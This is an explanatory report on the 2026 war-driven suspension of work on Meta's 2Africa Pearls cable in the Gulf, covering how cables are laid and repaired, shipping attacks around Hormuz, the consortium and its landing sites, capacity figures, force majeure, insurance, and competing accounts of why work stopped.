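# The 2026 pause of Meta's 2Africa cable in the Gulf and the exposure of the region's internet routes

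## How undersea cables are laid and repaired, and how the war closed the Gulf

2Africa is an undersea internet cable system, roughly 45,000 km long, that Meta and seven partners are building around Africa. One branch, 2Africa Pearls, will run to the Gulf states, Pakistan and India. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Gulf Times, that the French state-owned contractor Alcatel Submarine Networks (ASN) had stopped work on Pearls because it could no longer operate safely during the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. Much of the cable already lay on the sea floor, but ASN had not connected it to all its stations on shore.

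### Building a cable

Undersea cables carry over 99% of the data that passes between continents, according to TeleGeography, a research firm that follows the industry. Lasers at one end send pulses of light down glass fibres about as thin as a human hair, and receivers at the other end pick them up. Layers of metal and plastic protect the fibres, and in the deep ocean the cable is about as wide as a garden hose. Satellites are no real substitute because sending the same data through them costs 2,800 times as much, according to an estimate cited by TeleGeography.

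Companies like Meta hire specialist firms to lay their cables, and four of these firms (ASN, SubCom of the United States, NEC of Japan and HMN Tech of China) handle the vast majority of projects. A buyer whose contractor stops work therefore has few alternatives.

Planning and paperwork take up much of the time needed to lay a cable. The *Report of the Working Groups* (2026) from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, gives a rough figure of 30 months or less for a cable across an ocean. Choosing the route takes the first three to six months. Survey ships map the depth and shape of the seabed along the possible routes, and planners keep the cable away from fishing grounds, anchorages, steep slopes and geological faults.

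Permits take longer, six to twelve months on average, because the owners need permission from each state whose waters the cable enters. ITU describes this as the most critical phase, and in some projects it continues until installation is nearly over. The number of governments matters more than the distance, so a cable across the Pacific from Japan to the United States is easier to permit than a far shorter one in the Mediterranean. Systems with many branches are also harder than a line between two points, and a consortium has more interests to reconcile than a single owner. Pearls has all of these complications, with landings planned in nine countries.

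A cable ship loads the finished cable and lays it while sailing slowly along the surveyed route. In deep water the cable rests on the bottom. Nearer the shore, where anchors and fishing gear can reach it, it often has an extra jacket of steel wire, and the crew buries it one to three metres down, usually with a towed plough. TeleGeography estimates that burial covers 12% of the world's cable length but takes up 60% of the time and cost of installation at sea. The Gulf is nowhere much deeper than 100 metres, so a cable there probably needs burial along most of its route.

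At each landing, the crew brings an end of the cable ashore, and technicians connect it to a landing station, a secure building near the coast where equipment passes data to the land network. Every country on a branch needs its own connection. Engineers then send test signals through the fibres between stations to check for breaks, bad joints and lost light before the owners accept the system and open it to traffic. These last steps involve a tiny part of the cable's length, but no segment can enter service without them, so Pearls could not be used even though most of it was on the sea floor.

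A cable ship at work cannot quickly move out of danger in a war. While laying cable, it moves slowly with the cable trailing from its stern to the seabed, and a sharp turn or a burst of speed could damage the cable or lose it. A repair ship is even more exposed. Mauldin (2026), TeleGeography's research director, notes in *Navigating Hostile Waters* that it must stay stationary over the fault, which makes it vulnerable in hostile waters. A tanker making 13 knots can travel the length of the Strait of Hormuz in about seven hours, whereas a repair takes days. ASN's ship, the Ile de Batz, had already been working in the Gulf for a few months when the war stopped it.

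Cable ships are also scarce. TeleGeography counts 62 worldwide for installation and repair combined, so no owner can treat one as expendable. Reuters' *The Hormuz digital chokepoint* (2026) reports that both owners and insurers have to weigh the risk from fighting and mines.

### Repairs and faults

A repair starts on land, where engineers at the landing stations run tests to find roughly where the cable is faulty. The repair ship's operator obtains permits for those waters, and the ship sails out with spare cable on board. At the site, the crew usually drags a grapnel, a kind of hook, along the seabed until it catches the cable. If the cable is damaged but not severed, the crew normally cuts it in two on the seabed to bring each end to the surface. In a sterile room on board, technicians splice a length of spare cable between the two ends, fusing the glass fibres one at a time. After testing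 the repaired cable, the crew lowers it back to the seabed, and in shallow water they may send down a remotely operated vehicle to rebury it with jets of water.

Most of the delay comes before repair work starts. TeleGeography puts the average wait between a fault and the start of work at about a month and a half worldwide. Sailing takes up little of that time; the ship mostly sits in port, often waiting for a permit. Repair times vary widely. *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body, gives the example of two cables that broke in the Baltic in November 2024 and were working again within two weeks. *You've Read About Submarine Cable Breaks. Now Read About the Repairs* (Mauldin, 2025) describes a slower repair near Taiwan, where operators detected a break in late January and had the cable back in service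 in early March. TeleGeography says the global average has lengthened largely because of a growing number of faults in Asia and the Middle East, where the rules can be burdensome. Repairs near the Gulf were therefore likely to be slow even in peacetime.

Cable faults are routine. ICPC counts about 150 to 200 a year worldwide and attributes 70 to 80% of them to accidental human activity, chiefly fishing and ships' anchors. Natural hazards, abrasion and equipment failure cause most of the rest. Deliberate damage, including incidents of unclear intent, accounts for less than 1% of faults a year. ICPC has no data on sabotage by states, but it believes there has been no verified case since the Second World War.

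The yearly number of faults has also held steady while the network has grown from 1 million km of cable in 2014 to about 1.7 million km in 2025. That works out to one fault for every 5,000 to 6,700 km in 2014 and one for every 8,500 to 11,300 km in 2025. ICPC credits better burial and more careful routes.

It is doubtful how far these averages apply to the Gulf in 2026. ICPC finds damage most common in water shallower than 300 metres with heavy shipping or fishing, which describes nearly all of the Gulf in peacetime. War also causes accidental damage, which would presumably still be recorded under anchors when a ship loses power after a missile strike, drops its anchor and drags it across cables, as happened in the Red Sea in 2024.

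### The waters around Arabia

The Gulf, also known as the Persian or Arabian Gulf, lies between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula. Its only exit is the Strait of Hormuz, which is about 167 km long and less than 40 km wide at its narrowest, with Iran to the north and Oman's Musandam Peninsula to the south. The strait leads to the Gulf of Oman, which opens into the Arabian Sea and the Indian Ocean.

Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar have no other coast. A ship from the open ocean can reach them only through Hormuz, and so can an undersea cable, although data (unlike a tanker) can also travel overland through a neighbouring country. The other Gulf states are better off:

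- The United Arab Emirates has most of its coast inside the Gulf but a short stretch outside, on the Gulf of Oman. Its undersea cables largely land there, at Fujairah, as Mauldin notes in his 2026 article.
- Saudi Arabia has a second coast on the Red Sea, where the vast majority of its international capacity comes ashore.
- Oman's main coast lies wholly outside the strait.
- Iran has ports on both sides of it.

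The Red Sea is on the other side of the peninsula, between Arabia and Africa. Cables cross Egypt between its northern end and the Mediterranean, and ships and cables leave its southern end through another narrow strait, the Bab al-Mandeb, between Yemen and the Horn of Africa. The main cables between Europe and Asia take this route and stay at least about 900 miles (some 1,450 km) from Hormuz, according to Mauldin. The danger in the Red Sea comes from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement aligned with Iran, and it has not risen and fallen with the danger in the Gulf. In mid-April 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 032 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026), a naval bulletin for merchant ships, rated the threat "critical" for the region as a whole but only "moderate" at the Bab al-Mandeb, with no confirmed incidents.

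### The war at sea, February to December 2026

Shipping through Hormuz has not returned to normal since the war began. The main dates are these:

- 28 February: The United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, announced the closure of the strait the same day, according to the timeline in Annahar's *Inside the 2026 Hormuz crisis* (2026). Major shipping companies suspended their Gulf operations on 1 March, and on 4 March the IRGC declared "complete control" of the strait.
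- 16 March: MEA Tech Watch's *2Africa Pearls deployment on hold as ASN cites force majeure* (2026) relayed the reports that the cable work had stopped. Neither company confirmed them to Bloomberg that month: ASN referred its questions to Meta, and Meta declined to comment.
- 8 April: A 14-day ceasefire between the United States and Iran took effect. It did little for shipping. Bloomberg's *Why US-Iran Ceasefire Hasn’t Led to Hormuz Reopening* (2026) found only a handful of ships leaving the Gulf by the next morning, when about 135 cross the strait on a normal day.
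- 13 April: The US Navy began a blockade of ships going to and from Iran.
- 18 April: Iran reversed a brief reopening of the strait and fired on ships that tried to pass. Metz and Magdy (2026), in *Iran closes Strait of Hormuz over U.S. blockade and fires on ships*, describe this as retaliation for the blockade.
- 18 June: The United States suspended its blockade under a 14-point memorandum, in exchange for which Iran was to reopen the strait. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, started to evacuate stranded ships.
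- 25 June: An attack on a vessel in the Gulf of Oman led IMO (2026) to pause the evacuation. Four days later the ship insurer's bulletin Skuld's *Maritime security update* (2026) wrote of an interruption to an "early and tentative recovery phase".
- 14 July: After further Iranian attacks on ships, the United States restored the blockade, as BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. military restores blockade in response to Iran’s attacks on ships* (2026) reported. Tanker traffic had already plunged by 10 July, according to Nurmamat (2026), in *Tanker transit through Strait of Hormuz plunges as US-Iran ceasefire fractures*.
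- October: Attacks on ships reached their highest monthly number of the war.
- 8 November: Iran struck Didamar, an Omani island in the strait that hosts radar and satellite equipment. Earlier in the month US forces had hit Iran's Qeshm Island.
- 2 December: IMO's count of incidents involving commercial vessels since the start of the war reached at least 150, with at least 26 sailors dead. Al Jazeera gave these figures in an article that ran as Dominican Republic Post's *Mapping 150 ship attacks in Strait of Hormuz and beyond* (2026).

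October totals vary with the area and the counting rules, but the sources agree that attacks increased. The IMO counted 35 incidents for the month, while the British navy's reporting centre, which ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) used, counted 31. *Ship attacks in Strait of Hormuz hit record high in October* (Adomaitis, 2026) reports that a researcher at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy had recorded 28 by 23 October, already the most in any month since the institute's records began in 2017.

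This was partly because more tankers were there to hit. Adomaitis found that freight rates above $1 million a day had drawn shipowners back into the Gulf. Analysts told ABC News that Iran wanted to make the US-backed passage along the Omani shore too dangerous to use, to pressure Washington into ending its own blockade. Neither side had given way by early December. Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, wrote that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions in full, including lifting sanctions, according to *Why are attacks intensifying in the Strait of Hormuz and what’s next?* (2026), another Al Jazeera article, reprinted by Dominican Republic Post.

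The Gulf is only partly closed, and oil has kept moving. The ship-tracking service MarineTraffic counted 107 crossings in the week to 29 November, compared with around 945 in a normal week, based on Bloomberg's daily rate. The real number is probably higher, because some tankers now cross with their tracking systems off and transfer their cargo to larger ships on the other side. A cable ship could also switch off its tracker, but it would still have to stay in one place for days. ABC News reports that most of the attacked ships were close to the Omani coast, and according to Mauldin, all the existing Hormuz cables run through those waters.

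## What Meta's 2Africa cable and its Gulf branch were built to connect

Meta, then called Facebook, announced 2Africa in May 2020. In *2Africa*, a post on its engineering blog, the company promised a 37,000 km cable linking 23 countries in Africa, the Middle East and Europe, with nearly three times the capacity of all the undersea cables then serving Africa. Traffic for Asia would have to transfer to other cables.

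Sixteen months later, Facebook's *2Africa Pearls subsea cable connects Africa, Europe, and Asia* (2021) announced the Pearls branch, with landings in Oman, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, Iraq, Pakistan, India and Saudi Arabia. The system grew by 8,000 km to more than 45,000 km, although some of the added length probably went to other new branches, such as those to the Canary Islands and the Seychelles. Facebook also raised the number of people it said the system would serve from 1.2 billion to 3 billion. The new figure appears to count the whole population of each country. Pearls accounts for 60% of it, and most of those people live in India.

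The consortium first hoped to open the system in late 2023, but by April 2022 it was aiming for 2024, according to *Key milestones*, the timeline on 2Africa's website. Meta's *Connecting Africa and the World* (2025) announced the completion of the core system in November 2025, with Pearls to follow in 2026.

"Complete" overstated the system's progress. Meta said the system currently reached 33 countries, the same figure Facebook gave in 2021 for the finished system, including Pearls. On 2Africa's website, the consortium counted completed landings in at least 17 countries and described the core as ready for service in most of the countries where it lands. Gulf Times noted that a segment in the Red Sea was also still missing.

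### The owners and the open-access rule

Meta managed the project and shares ownership with seven telecoms companies. Bayobab, part of the South African mobile group MTN, and WIOCC, a wholesaler that sells capacity to other operators, specialise in African networks. Orange, Vodafone and China Mobile International belong to large groups based in France, Britain and China. Telecom Egypt supplies the land crossing between the Red Sea and the Mediterranean, and center3, a subsidiary of Saudi Telecom (stc), brings the cable into Saudi Arabia. Bharti Airtel of India and MainOne of Nigeria worked on particular segments but did not join the ownership group.

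Building such an expensive cable as a consortium lowers the cost and risk for each investor. The investors also run their own fibre and can sell capacity on it as they like. WIOCC, for instance, offers capacity from 1 gigabit to 1 terabit per second.

center3's main contribution to the core system is a branch to Yanbu, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. From there customers can continue to its data centre in Jeddah, where they can connect to other carriers and cloud companies. stc also has a land network that reaches all of Saudi Arabia's neighbours. With Pearls, the group would gain landings on the Gulf coast at Al Khobar and in Bahrain, so it could sell a path from one side of the peninsula to the other. EnterpriseAM singled out center3 as a partner that the pause affects directly.

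According to 2Africa's website, the consortium's open-access rule requires the operator of every landing station to sell wholesale access at fair and reasonable prices, on transparent terms that are the same for all. The consortium can penalise an operator that refuses and, as a last resort, disconnect the station. The rule deals with an old problem in the industry, where a cable with plenty of capacity can still do little for a country if one company controls the landing station and overcharges others to use it.

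How well the rule works in practice is hard to judge. Disconnection would also hurt the country's internet users, so the threat may not be very credible, and several consortium members run landing stations themselves. The rule also applies only at the landing, so it cannot force down the price of carrying data from the coast to a city inland.

### How much data it can carry

Sources usually put 2Africa's capacity at 180 Tbit/s, and many also give a number of fibre pairs. *A Historic Moment For Pakistan!* (2025), by Transworld Associates, the company landing the cable in Karachi, gives 180 Tbit/s on 16 pairs, or 11.25 Tbit/s per pair. But Meta gives 21 Tbit/s per pair for the western segment, which runs from England to South Africa.

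The right figure for the western trunk is 21 Tbit/s per pair, because the trunk has 8 pairs, not 16. That makes 168 Tbit/s in total, which Meta seems to have rounded up to "up to 180". Sixteen is the most pairs that any part of the system has, and the consortium promises 180 Tbit/s only on "key parts" of it. The figure of 11.25 seems to come from dividing the total for one part of the system by the number of pairs in another.

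AlgeriaTech's *A Cable System That Rewrites the Map* gives a capacity of more than 30 Tbit/s for each of 16 fibre pairs in the Mediterranean. A higher figure per pair is plausible on a shorter segment, because the signal degrades less. But 16 pairs at 30 Tbit/s would carry 480 Tbit/s, and the same article puts the total at "over 180", so at least one of its numbers is probably wrong.

Older cables had at most eight fibre pairs. 2Africa can have up to 16 because ASN used a design called spatial division multiplexing. Long undersea cables need amplifiers along the seabed to strengthen the light, and the power for these amplifiers is limited because it comes from the shore through a conductor in the cable. The newer design spreads this power over more fibre pairs. Each pair may carry somewhat less than it could alone, but the cable as a whole carries more. 2Africa also has optical switches that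 let its owners shift capacity between routes, so a country's share can change.

None of these figures is specific to Pearls. The closest is an estimate in Total Telecom that Airtel's part in the project would bring India more than 100 Tbit/s. That would take five fibre pairs at the western segment's rate, or nine at 11.25 Tbit/s. A 16-pair cable could carry either, so the estimate does not show which rate applies.

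All of these numbers are maximums, since owners normally install equipment for only part of a cable's capacity at first and add more as demand grows. In 2020, Meta said 2Africa would have nearly three times the combined capacity of all the cables serving Africa, but the consortium now promises only that it will have more than all of them together.

### Where Pearls comes ashore

Half of the planned landings are on each side of the strait. The table leaves out Abu Dhabi, which lies inside the strait and is on the consortium's 2021 list.

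| Landing | Local operator | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside the Strait of Hormuz** | | |
| Mumbai, India | Bharti Airtel | Landed by March 2025 |
| Karachi, Pakistan | Transworld Associates | Landed by February 2025, not in service |
| Kalba, UAE | e& | Unclear; e& reported a working UAE connection in February 2026 but did not name Kalba |
| Barka, Oman | Ooredoo Oman | Agreed in 2024, landing unconfirmed |
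| Salalah, Oman | Ooredoo Oman | Agreed in 2024, landing unconfirmed |
| **Inside the Strait of Hormuz** | | |
| Doha, Qatar | Vodafone Qatar | Unclear |
| Manama, Bahrain | stc | Probably landed in June 2025 |
| Al Khobar, Saudi Arabia | stc | Unclear |
| Kuwait City, Kuwait | KEMS Zajil Telecom | Unclear |
| Al-Faw, Iraq | ITPC, a state company | Unclear |

Plans for the UAE and Oman have changed since 2021. Zawya's *e& will land world's largest subsea cable in the UAE* named only Kalba as the gateway to the country, so e&, the Emirati telecoms group, may have dropped Abu Dhabi. Engadget's *Facebook's 2Africa to become the longest subsea cable in the world* included Salalah, but the consortium's own list did not. Ooredoo Oman later agreed to land the cable at Salalah and Barka, according to Zawya's *Ooredoo to land world's largest subsea cable system*. Ooredoo has since opened its Salalah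 station, but Mobile Europe's *Ooredoo opens Salalah data centre and cable landing station* still described 2Africa as a cable the company had agreed to bring in.

A cable can reach shore long before it carries traffic. In Karachi, the crew first installed the shore end, a short stretch of cable that runs out from the beach and is later joined to the rest, which a ship lays. This work began at Hawkes Bay on 1 December 2024, and deep-water laying was to start the following April, according to The Express Tribune's *PTA takes steps to improve telecom connectivity* (2024). The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority expected service by the end of 2025, according to its *PTA Highlights Progress on 2Africa Submarine Cable System in Pakistan* (2024).

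That date passed before the war began. MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan Expands International Internet Capacity to 17 Tbps* reports that a later briefing from the regulator still listed 2Africa among the projects in progress. Pakistan Press Foundation's *Pakistan Expands International Bandwidth with Launch of SEA-ME-WE 6 Submarine Cable* lists six operational cables, and 2Africa is not one of them.

The UAE is the only place on the branch where an operator has reported a working connection. On 9 February 2026, less than three weeks before the war, e& (2026) announced that it had connected 2Africa to its SmartHub data centre and brought the cable's capacity into service locally. Semafor's *Gulf expands data connectivity with new subsea cable system* (2026) reported this a few days later.

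If e& is right, part of Pearls outside the strait can carry traffic and may already do so. But a cable needs a working station at each end, and e& named only SmartHub. The other end could be Mumbai or a station on the African trunk. e& also did not mention Kalba, the obvious place for the cable to come ashore. The claim is plausible, since 2Africa's owners have opened other parts of the system one at a time, but it comes from a company with capacity to sell. The consortium's website still lists the whole extension as expected in 2026.

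Less is known about the stations inside the strait. RCR Wireless' *War halts work on submarine cable link in the Persian Gulf* reported that several had no connection when work stopped, but did not identify them. In June 2025, stc's Bahraini company announced a "milestone" for the country's connectivity, which was probably the cable's arrival in Manama.

### Whether Pearls could reach Europe without the Red Sea section

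Facebook and the consortium did not say where Pearls joins the trunk when they announced the branch. RCR Wireless reports that it runs from the Arabian Sea into the Gulf, so the junction is presumably off southern Arabia or the Horn of Africa. The direct route from there to Europe goes up the Red Sea to Ras Ghareb in Egypt, overland to Port Said, and through the Mediterranean.

Telecom Egypt finished the Egyptian part of 2Africa in December 2020, before ASN had laid any of the cable at sea. Two separate land routes run beside the Suez Canal, and the plan adds an undersea link between Ras Ghareb and Suez, so that no single break cuts the crossing. But data from Pearls must first reach Ras Ghareb through the Red Sea, where a section of 2Africa is missing.

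A finished Pearls could not, therefore, use 2Africa's short route to Europe until the owners close that gap. It would have three ways around it:

- **Around Africa.** If the junction lies south of the gap, data could go down the east coast to South Africa and up the west coast to Portugal and Britain. The stretch between Kenya and South Africa opened in June 2024. The trunk between Kenya and the junction would have to work too. The sea route from Mumbai to London is roughly 8,000 km longer around the Cape than through Suez, which for light in a fibre means a delay of about 40 milliseconds each way. Few people would notice this while watching a film, but it matters for video calls and some financial services.
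- **Across Saudi Arabia.** Data could leave the cable at Al Khobar and cross the country on stc's network to Jeddah or Yanbu. It could then rejoin 2Africa, provided the stretch from Yanbu to Egypt is working, or switch to another cable. Al Khobar is inside the strait, however, so traffic from India and Pakistan would have to pass through Hormuz first, or come ashore at Kalba or Barka and do the whole journey by land.
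- **On other undersea cables.** 2Africa connects to Sea-Me-We 5 and AAE-1, two older systems between Asia and Europe. They run through the Red Sea as well, so this gets around the missing section but not the danger there.

Until then, Pearls would mainly be a regional cable between India, Pakistan and the Gulf, perhaps with a link to East Africa. It would still be useful, since a good deal of traffic goes to data centres within the region. But customers who wanted a fast connection to Europe would have to buy capacity from another operator for part of the route.

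### Who loses from the pause

Bloomberg's story in March began with Meta pausing part of an effort to expand internet service "across Africa", and other outlets also focused on Africa. Techsoma, a technology site, wrote that a landmark moment for African connectivity was under threat. The full headline of *War in the Gulf Interrupts the 2Africa Network*, from Kenya's TechTrends, included the phrase "the Bandwidth Africa Awaits".

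Although 2Africa as a whole is an African project, none of the nine countries on Pearls, its Gulf branch, is in Africa. The African countries already have much of what Meta promised them. On the west coast, the cable serves South Africa, Nigeria, Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire and continues to Portugal and Britain, according to Bayobab's *2Africa West*. Events in the Gulf do not reduce the capacity of that route.

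Even the economic forecast that Meta often cites does not seem to depend on Pearls. RTI International, a research institute, estimated that 2Africa would add about $36.9 billion to Africa's GDP within two to three years of opening, an increase of up to 0.58%. 2Africa's website calls this conservative because the consortium added more countries after RTI published its study, so RTI seems to have based its estimate on an earlier, smaller design. The forecast may still be too high, but the pause is no reason to lower it.

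The pause deprives East African operators of a more direct path to the Gulf and India, and of another option when a cable elsewhere fails. TechTrends says the finished system would strengthen links between African networks and Asia. For now, operators can reach Asia on other cables. The Red Sea gap hurts East Africa more, because it blocks 2Africa's short route to Europe.

India loses the most capacity if the estimate of 100 Tbit/s is right. Airtel expected the cable to boost the country's capacity significantly and help large cloud companies offer new services there, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Bharti Airtel and Meta extend 2Africa Pearls subsea cable system to India* (2022). But India has many other cables, so the pause will probably slow growth and raise wholesale prices rather than cause poor connections.

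Pakistan probably needs Pearls more. Its cables can carry a total of 17.21 Tbit/s, of which 13.01 was active when the regulator gave its briefing. A single fibre pair as good as those on 2Africa's western trunk would more than double the country's capacity. An extra cable could also carry traffic during repairs. Pakistan's link to Sea-Me-We 5 failed in November 2026, and service took ten days to return, according to Tanner's *SEA-ME-WE 5 connectivity to Pakistan restored after latest failure*. Dunya News' *Pakistan may face slower internet speed until December 6* (2026) identified the affected operator as Transworld, which could have fallen back on 2Africa if Pearls had opened on time.

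Karachi, Mumbai and Kalba are all outside the strait, so the consortium could in principle connect them to each other before the Gulf is safe. That would give Pakistan and India some of the benefit early. Whether it is practical depends on how much of the cable between the three cities is finished and how the owners have arranged its power supply.

The UAE is better placed than its neighbours if the February connection works. It risks losing business as a hub, because a cable landing is worth more when it connects to more places. EnterpriseAM's *Iran war delays Meta's subsea cable plans in the Gulf* describes the delay as a possible setback to the country's plan to carry traffic between Europe, Africa and Asia. Oman has a similar interest in its landings at Barka and Salalah.

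The pause delays the entire benefit of Pearls for Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait and Iraq, because their only landings on the cable are inside the Strait of Hormuz. Pearls would give them more capacity and a backup if another cable broke. Because it runs through the strait, they could use it to bypass Hormuz only by connecting to the Saudi land network at Al Khobar.

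## Why work stopped in March 2026 and what a restart requires

Almost everything known about the halt comes from one Bloomberg story, published on 12 or 13 March 2026, about two weeks into the war. ASN had sent its customers force majeure notices, which invoke a contract clause excusing a party for as long as an event outside its control prevents it from performing. According to Gulf Times, which carried the story, ASN's ship Ile de Batz was stranded near Dammam, a Saudi port close to the planned Pearls landing at Al Khobar.

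### How solid the report is

Bloomberg attributed its central claim, that ASN could no longer work safely, to people familiar with the matter. These unnamed sources seem to have included some of the customers who received the notices. Those customers would have known first-hand that the notices existed, but they would have known ASN's reasons only from what ASN told them. The experts Bloomberg quoted by name discussed cables in the region, not the contract.

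Some later articles overstated the sourcing. heise online's *Submarine cable system 2Africa* presented Bloomberg's account as coming from the company laying the cable, and MEA Tech Watch attributed the news about the ship to ASN. But ASN had only referred Bloomberg's questions to Meta, which declined to comment.

Two later pieces of evidence support the story. VesselFinder's ship-tracking record, *ILE DE BATZ*, shows the vessel arriving at Dammam on 18 February, ten days before the war. Ryan Sher, the chief operating officer of WIOCC, which is one of 2Africa's eight owners, also told the Financial Times in June that laying work would remain "on pause" until there were concrete security guarantees, according to Startmag's *The submarine cable blockade threatens the Gulf's tech ambitions*. This seems to be the first time an owner confirmed the halt on the record.

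The arrival date also suggests that the Ile de Batz may already have been in Dammam when the first strikes came, rather than fleeing there under fire, although it could have gone out to work after that date and returned later.

### Who decided to stop

ASN, the contractor, seems to have made the decision to keep the ship off the job, although Mobile Europe's *ASN ceases work on 2Africa cable citing force majeure* said that Meta had been forced to stop work. ASN invoked the force majeure clause, and the consortium's project stopped because no other contractor was there to finish it. Any other contractor's ships would have faced the same danger.

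Nothing suggests that the owners have cancelled Pearls. Pearls may not have been the only job affected, since Bloomberg reported notices to several customers about ASN's "cable-related contracts".

### How force majeure works in such contracts

ASN's contract with the consortium is not public. What follows is general practice in large construction contracts, and the terms for Pearls may differ.

A force majeure clause usually lists the events it covers, nearly always including war. The contractor has to show that such an event happened, that it could not have avoided the effects, and that the event prevents the work. Higher costs alone are rarely enough. The contractor also has to notify the customer promptly, often within a fixed number of days, and explain which obligations it cannot meet. If it waits too long, it may lose its protection, which could be why ASN sent its notices within two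 weeks of the first strikes.

The notice suspends only the obligations that the event affects. The contractor must still do what it reasonably can to limit the delay, such as preparing equipment or continuing work in safer waters, and must resume the suspended work once the event ends. The completion date moves back by the length of the delay, including the time to bring ships and crews back, and the contractor does not owe the usual damages for finishing late.

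The contract determines who pays for the delay. Often each side bears its own losses. ASN would then pay for an idle ship and its crew, while the owners would have money invested in a cable that earns nothing. But the standard contracts for large projects published by FIDIC, an international federation of engineers, let the contractor recover extra costs caused by war. If the Pearls contract has a similar term, Meta and its partners may be paying for part of ASN's wait.

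A long suspension can also give both sides a right to end the contract. Under FIDIC's standard forms, this right arises after 84 consecutive days, which Pearls would have reached by early June. Ending the contract would make little sense for either side, because the owners would have to find another firm willing to finish a mostly laid cable, and ASN would lose whatever it was still due to earn.

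Some companies ended force majeure soon after the United States and Iran signed their interim agreement in June. Kuwait's state oil company had lifted its declaration by 19 June, according to MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026). The company only needed to get tankers through the strait, while ASN needed weeks of safe work in one area. According to Startmag's summary of the Financial Times report, the clauses that stopped cable work were expected to remain in effect until a prolonged period of peace.

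### What war-risk insurance adds

Nobody has published ASN's insurance terms, so this paragraph also describes general practice. Ordinary ship insurance excludes damage from war, so owners buy separate war-risk cover. Before a ship enters an area that insurers consider dangerous, its owner has to tell them and usually pay an extra premium, set as a percentage of the ship's value. The extra premium typically covers seven days. Insurers can also cancel cover at a few days' notice and offer it again at a higher price.

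A tanker can cross the strait and leave the area within one insurance period, and freight rates in autumn 2026 were high enough to justify a high premium. A cable ship earns nothing extra for working in a war, and one that needed two months in the Gulf would have to renew its cover eight or nine times. One attack nearby could raise the price of the next renewal.

A high premium would not normally count as force majeure, since the work would still be possible. A refusal to insure the ship at any price might count, because no responsible owner would send a crew into a war zone without cover. It is not known whether ASN's insurers refused cover or what they charged. Bloomberg's sources gave safety as the reason for stopping work. Insurance may have mattered little at first and more as the months passed.

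The insurance market had not returned to normal by the June agreement. Hilotin reported in *Hormuz passage* in mid-June that mines and war-risk insurance were still holding back traffic. In late November The Swedish Club, a marine insurer, warned shipowners against non-essential trips through the Strait of Hormuz (Schuler, 2026, *Swedish Club Urges Ships to Avoid Strait of Hormuz*).

### Which explanation fits best

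Articles about the halt mention danger to the ship, the closure of the strait, and Iran's attacks on technology companies as possible causes. Danger to the ship has by far the best support.

Bloomberg's sources gave this reason, and it fits events at sea. On 11 March, just before the story appeared, two projectiles apparently hit the Mayuree Naree, a Thai-flagged cargo ship, and set its engine room on fire. The Omani navy rescued 20 of the crew. The Maritime Executive's *Danger in the Gulf from Abandoned Ships as One Grounds in Iran* reports that the empty ship then drifted across the strait and ran aground on Iran's Qeshm Island. It counted 20 commercial ships attacked since the start of the war. A cable ship would have faced both missiles and drifting wrecks, with little ability to avoid either.

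The Ile de Batz's French flag gave it no obvious protection. *Persian Gulf*, the crisis page of the French international ship register (RIF), warned that Iran had explicitly threatened any commercial vessel that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. *French ship crosses Strait of Hormuz in first Western European transit* (Mealha, 2026) reported that a container ship belonging to the French company CMA CGM got through in early April, apparently the first with Western European ties to do so since the war began. But on 5 May an Iranian projectile struck another of the company's ships, the San Antonio, and injured crew members. *French ship struck in Hormuz not under US escort* (Argus, 2026) quoted a US defence official as saying the company had not coordinated the trip with American forces.

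The closure of the strait is a weaker explanation for the halt, although RCR Wireless named it together with the regional tensions. It explains why the Ile de Batz could not leave the Gulf, but not why the ship stopped working there. The ship could have gone on from Dammam to Al Khobar, Manama, Doha, Kuwait City or Al-Faw without passing through Hormuz, as long as it had enough cable and parts on board. Over a longer period the closure matters more, because it keeps out replacement ships and supplies.

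Little evidence supports the third explanation. On 17 March Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf's tech infrastructure* (2026) mentioned the pause alongside Iran's threats to American technology firms and the damage to Amazon's data centres, but did not claim that these had caused it. It named seven firms under threat (Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir), and Meta was not among them. Work also stopped on Gulf cables not led by American technology companies, such as Sea-Me-We 6, whose owners include France's Orange.

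Iran's attacks on technology sites could have made the remaining work look riskier, because ASN still had to connect several landing stations. In Scientific American's *Iran's cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*, cable consultant Mike Constable said drones can reach landing stations far more easily than cables on the seabed. But no report says ASN gave this as a reason for stopping.

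### Did Iran's fee demand stop repairs?

A different account of the halt spread in May. On 9 May an Iranian military spokesman said that Iran would charge fees for internet cables. Windward, which sells ship-tracking data, then published *Alcatel Pauses Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs as Iran Demands ‘Protection Fees’*. On 18 May The National reported Windward's claim that the Iranian declaration had prompted ASN to pause all its repairs in the region. ASN had not answered the newspaper's questions. The same day, Iran International's *Alcatel pauses subsea cable repairs in Persian Gulf as Iran plans fees* (2026) also put the pause after the demand.

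The dates make this very unlikely. ASN had sent its notices by the time Bloomberg published its story, about eight weeks before the spokesman's announcement. Windward's article cited force majeure notices as evidence of a pause but didn't say when ASN had sent them. Windward seems to have mistaken the March notices for a response to what Iran did in May.

Windward may also have identified the wrong company. ASN was in the Gulf to install cables, and Mauldin says e-Marine, a company based in the UAE, handles repairs there. Cable owners usually arrange repairs through a maintenance agreement that keeps ships on standby, and the firm that laid a cable doesn't have to be the one that repairs it. ASN could have had repair work in the region under another contract, but Windward did not name any.

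Windward later removed ASN's name. The revised version, *Gulf Subsea Cable Repairs Pause as Iran Demands ‘Protection Fees’*, attributes the notices to "major cable-laying operators" and has no note explaining the change. Its headline still links the pause to the fees, and the article ends by promoting Windward's service for watching ships near cables.

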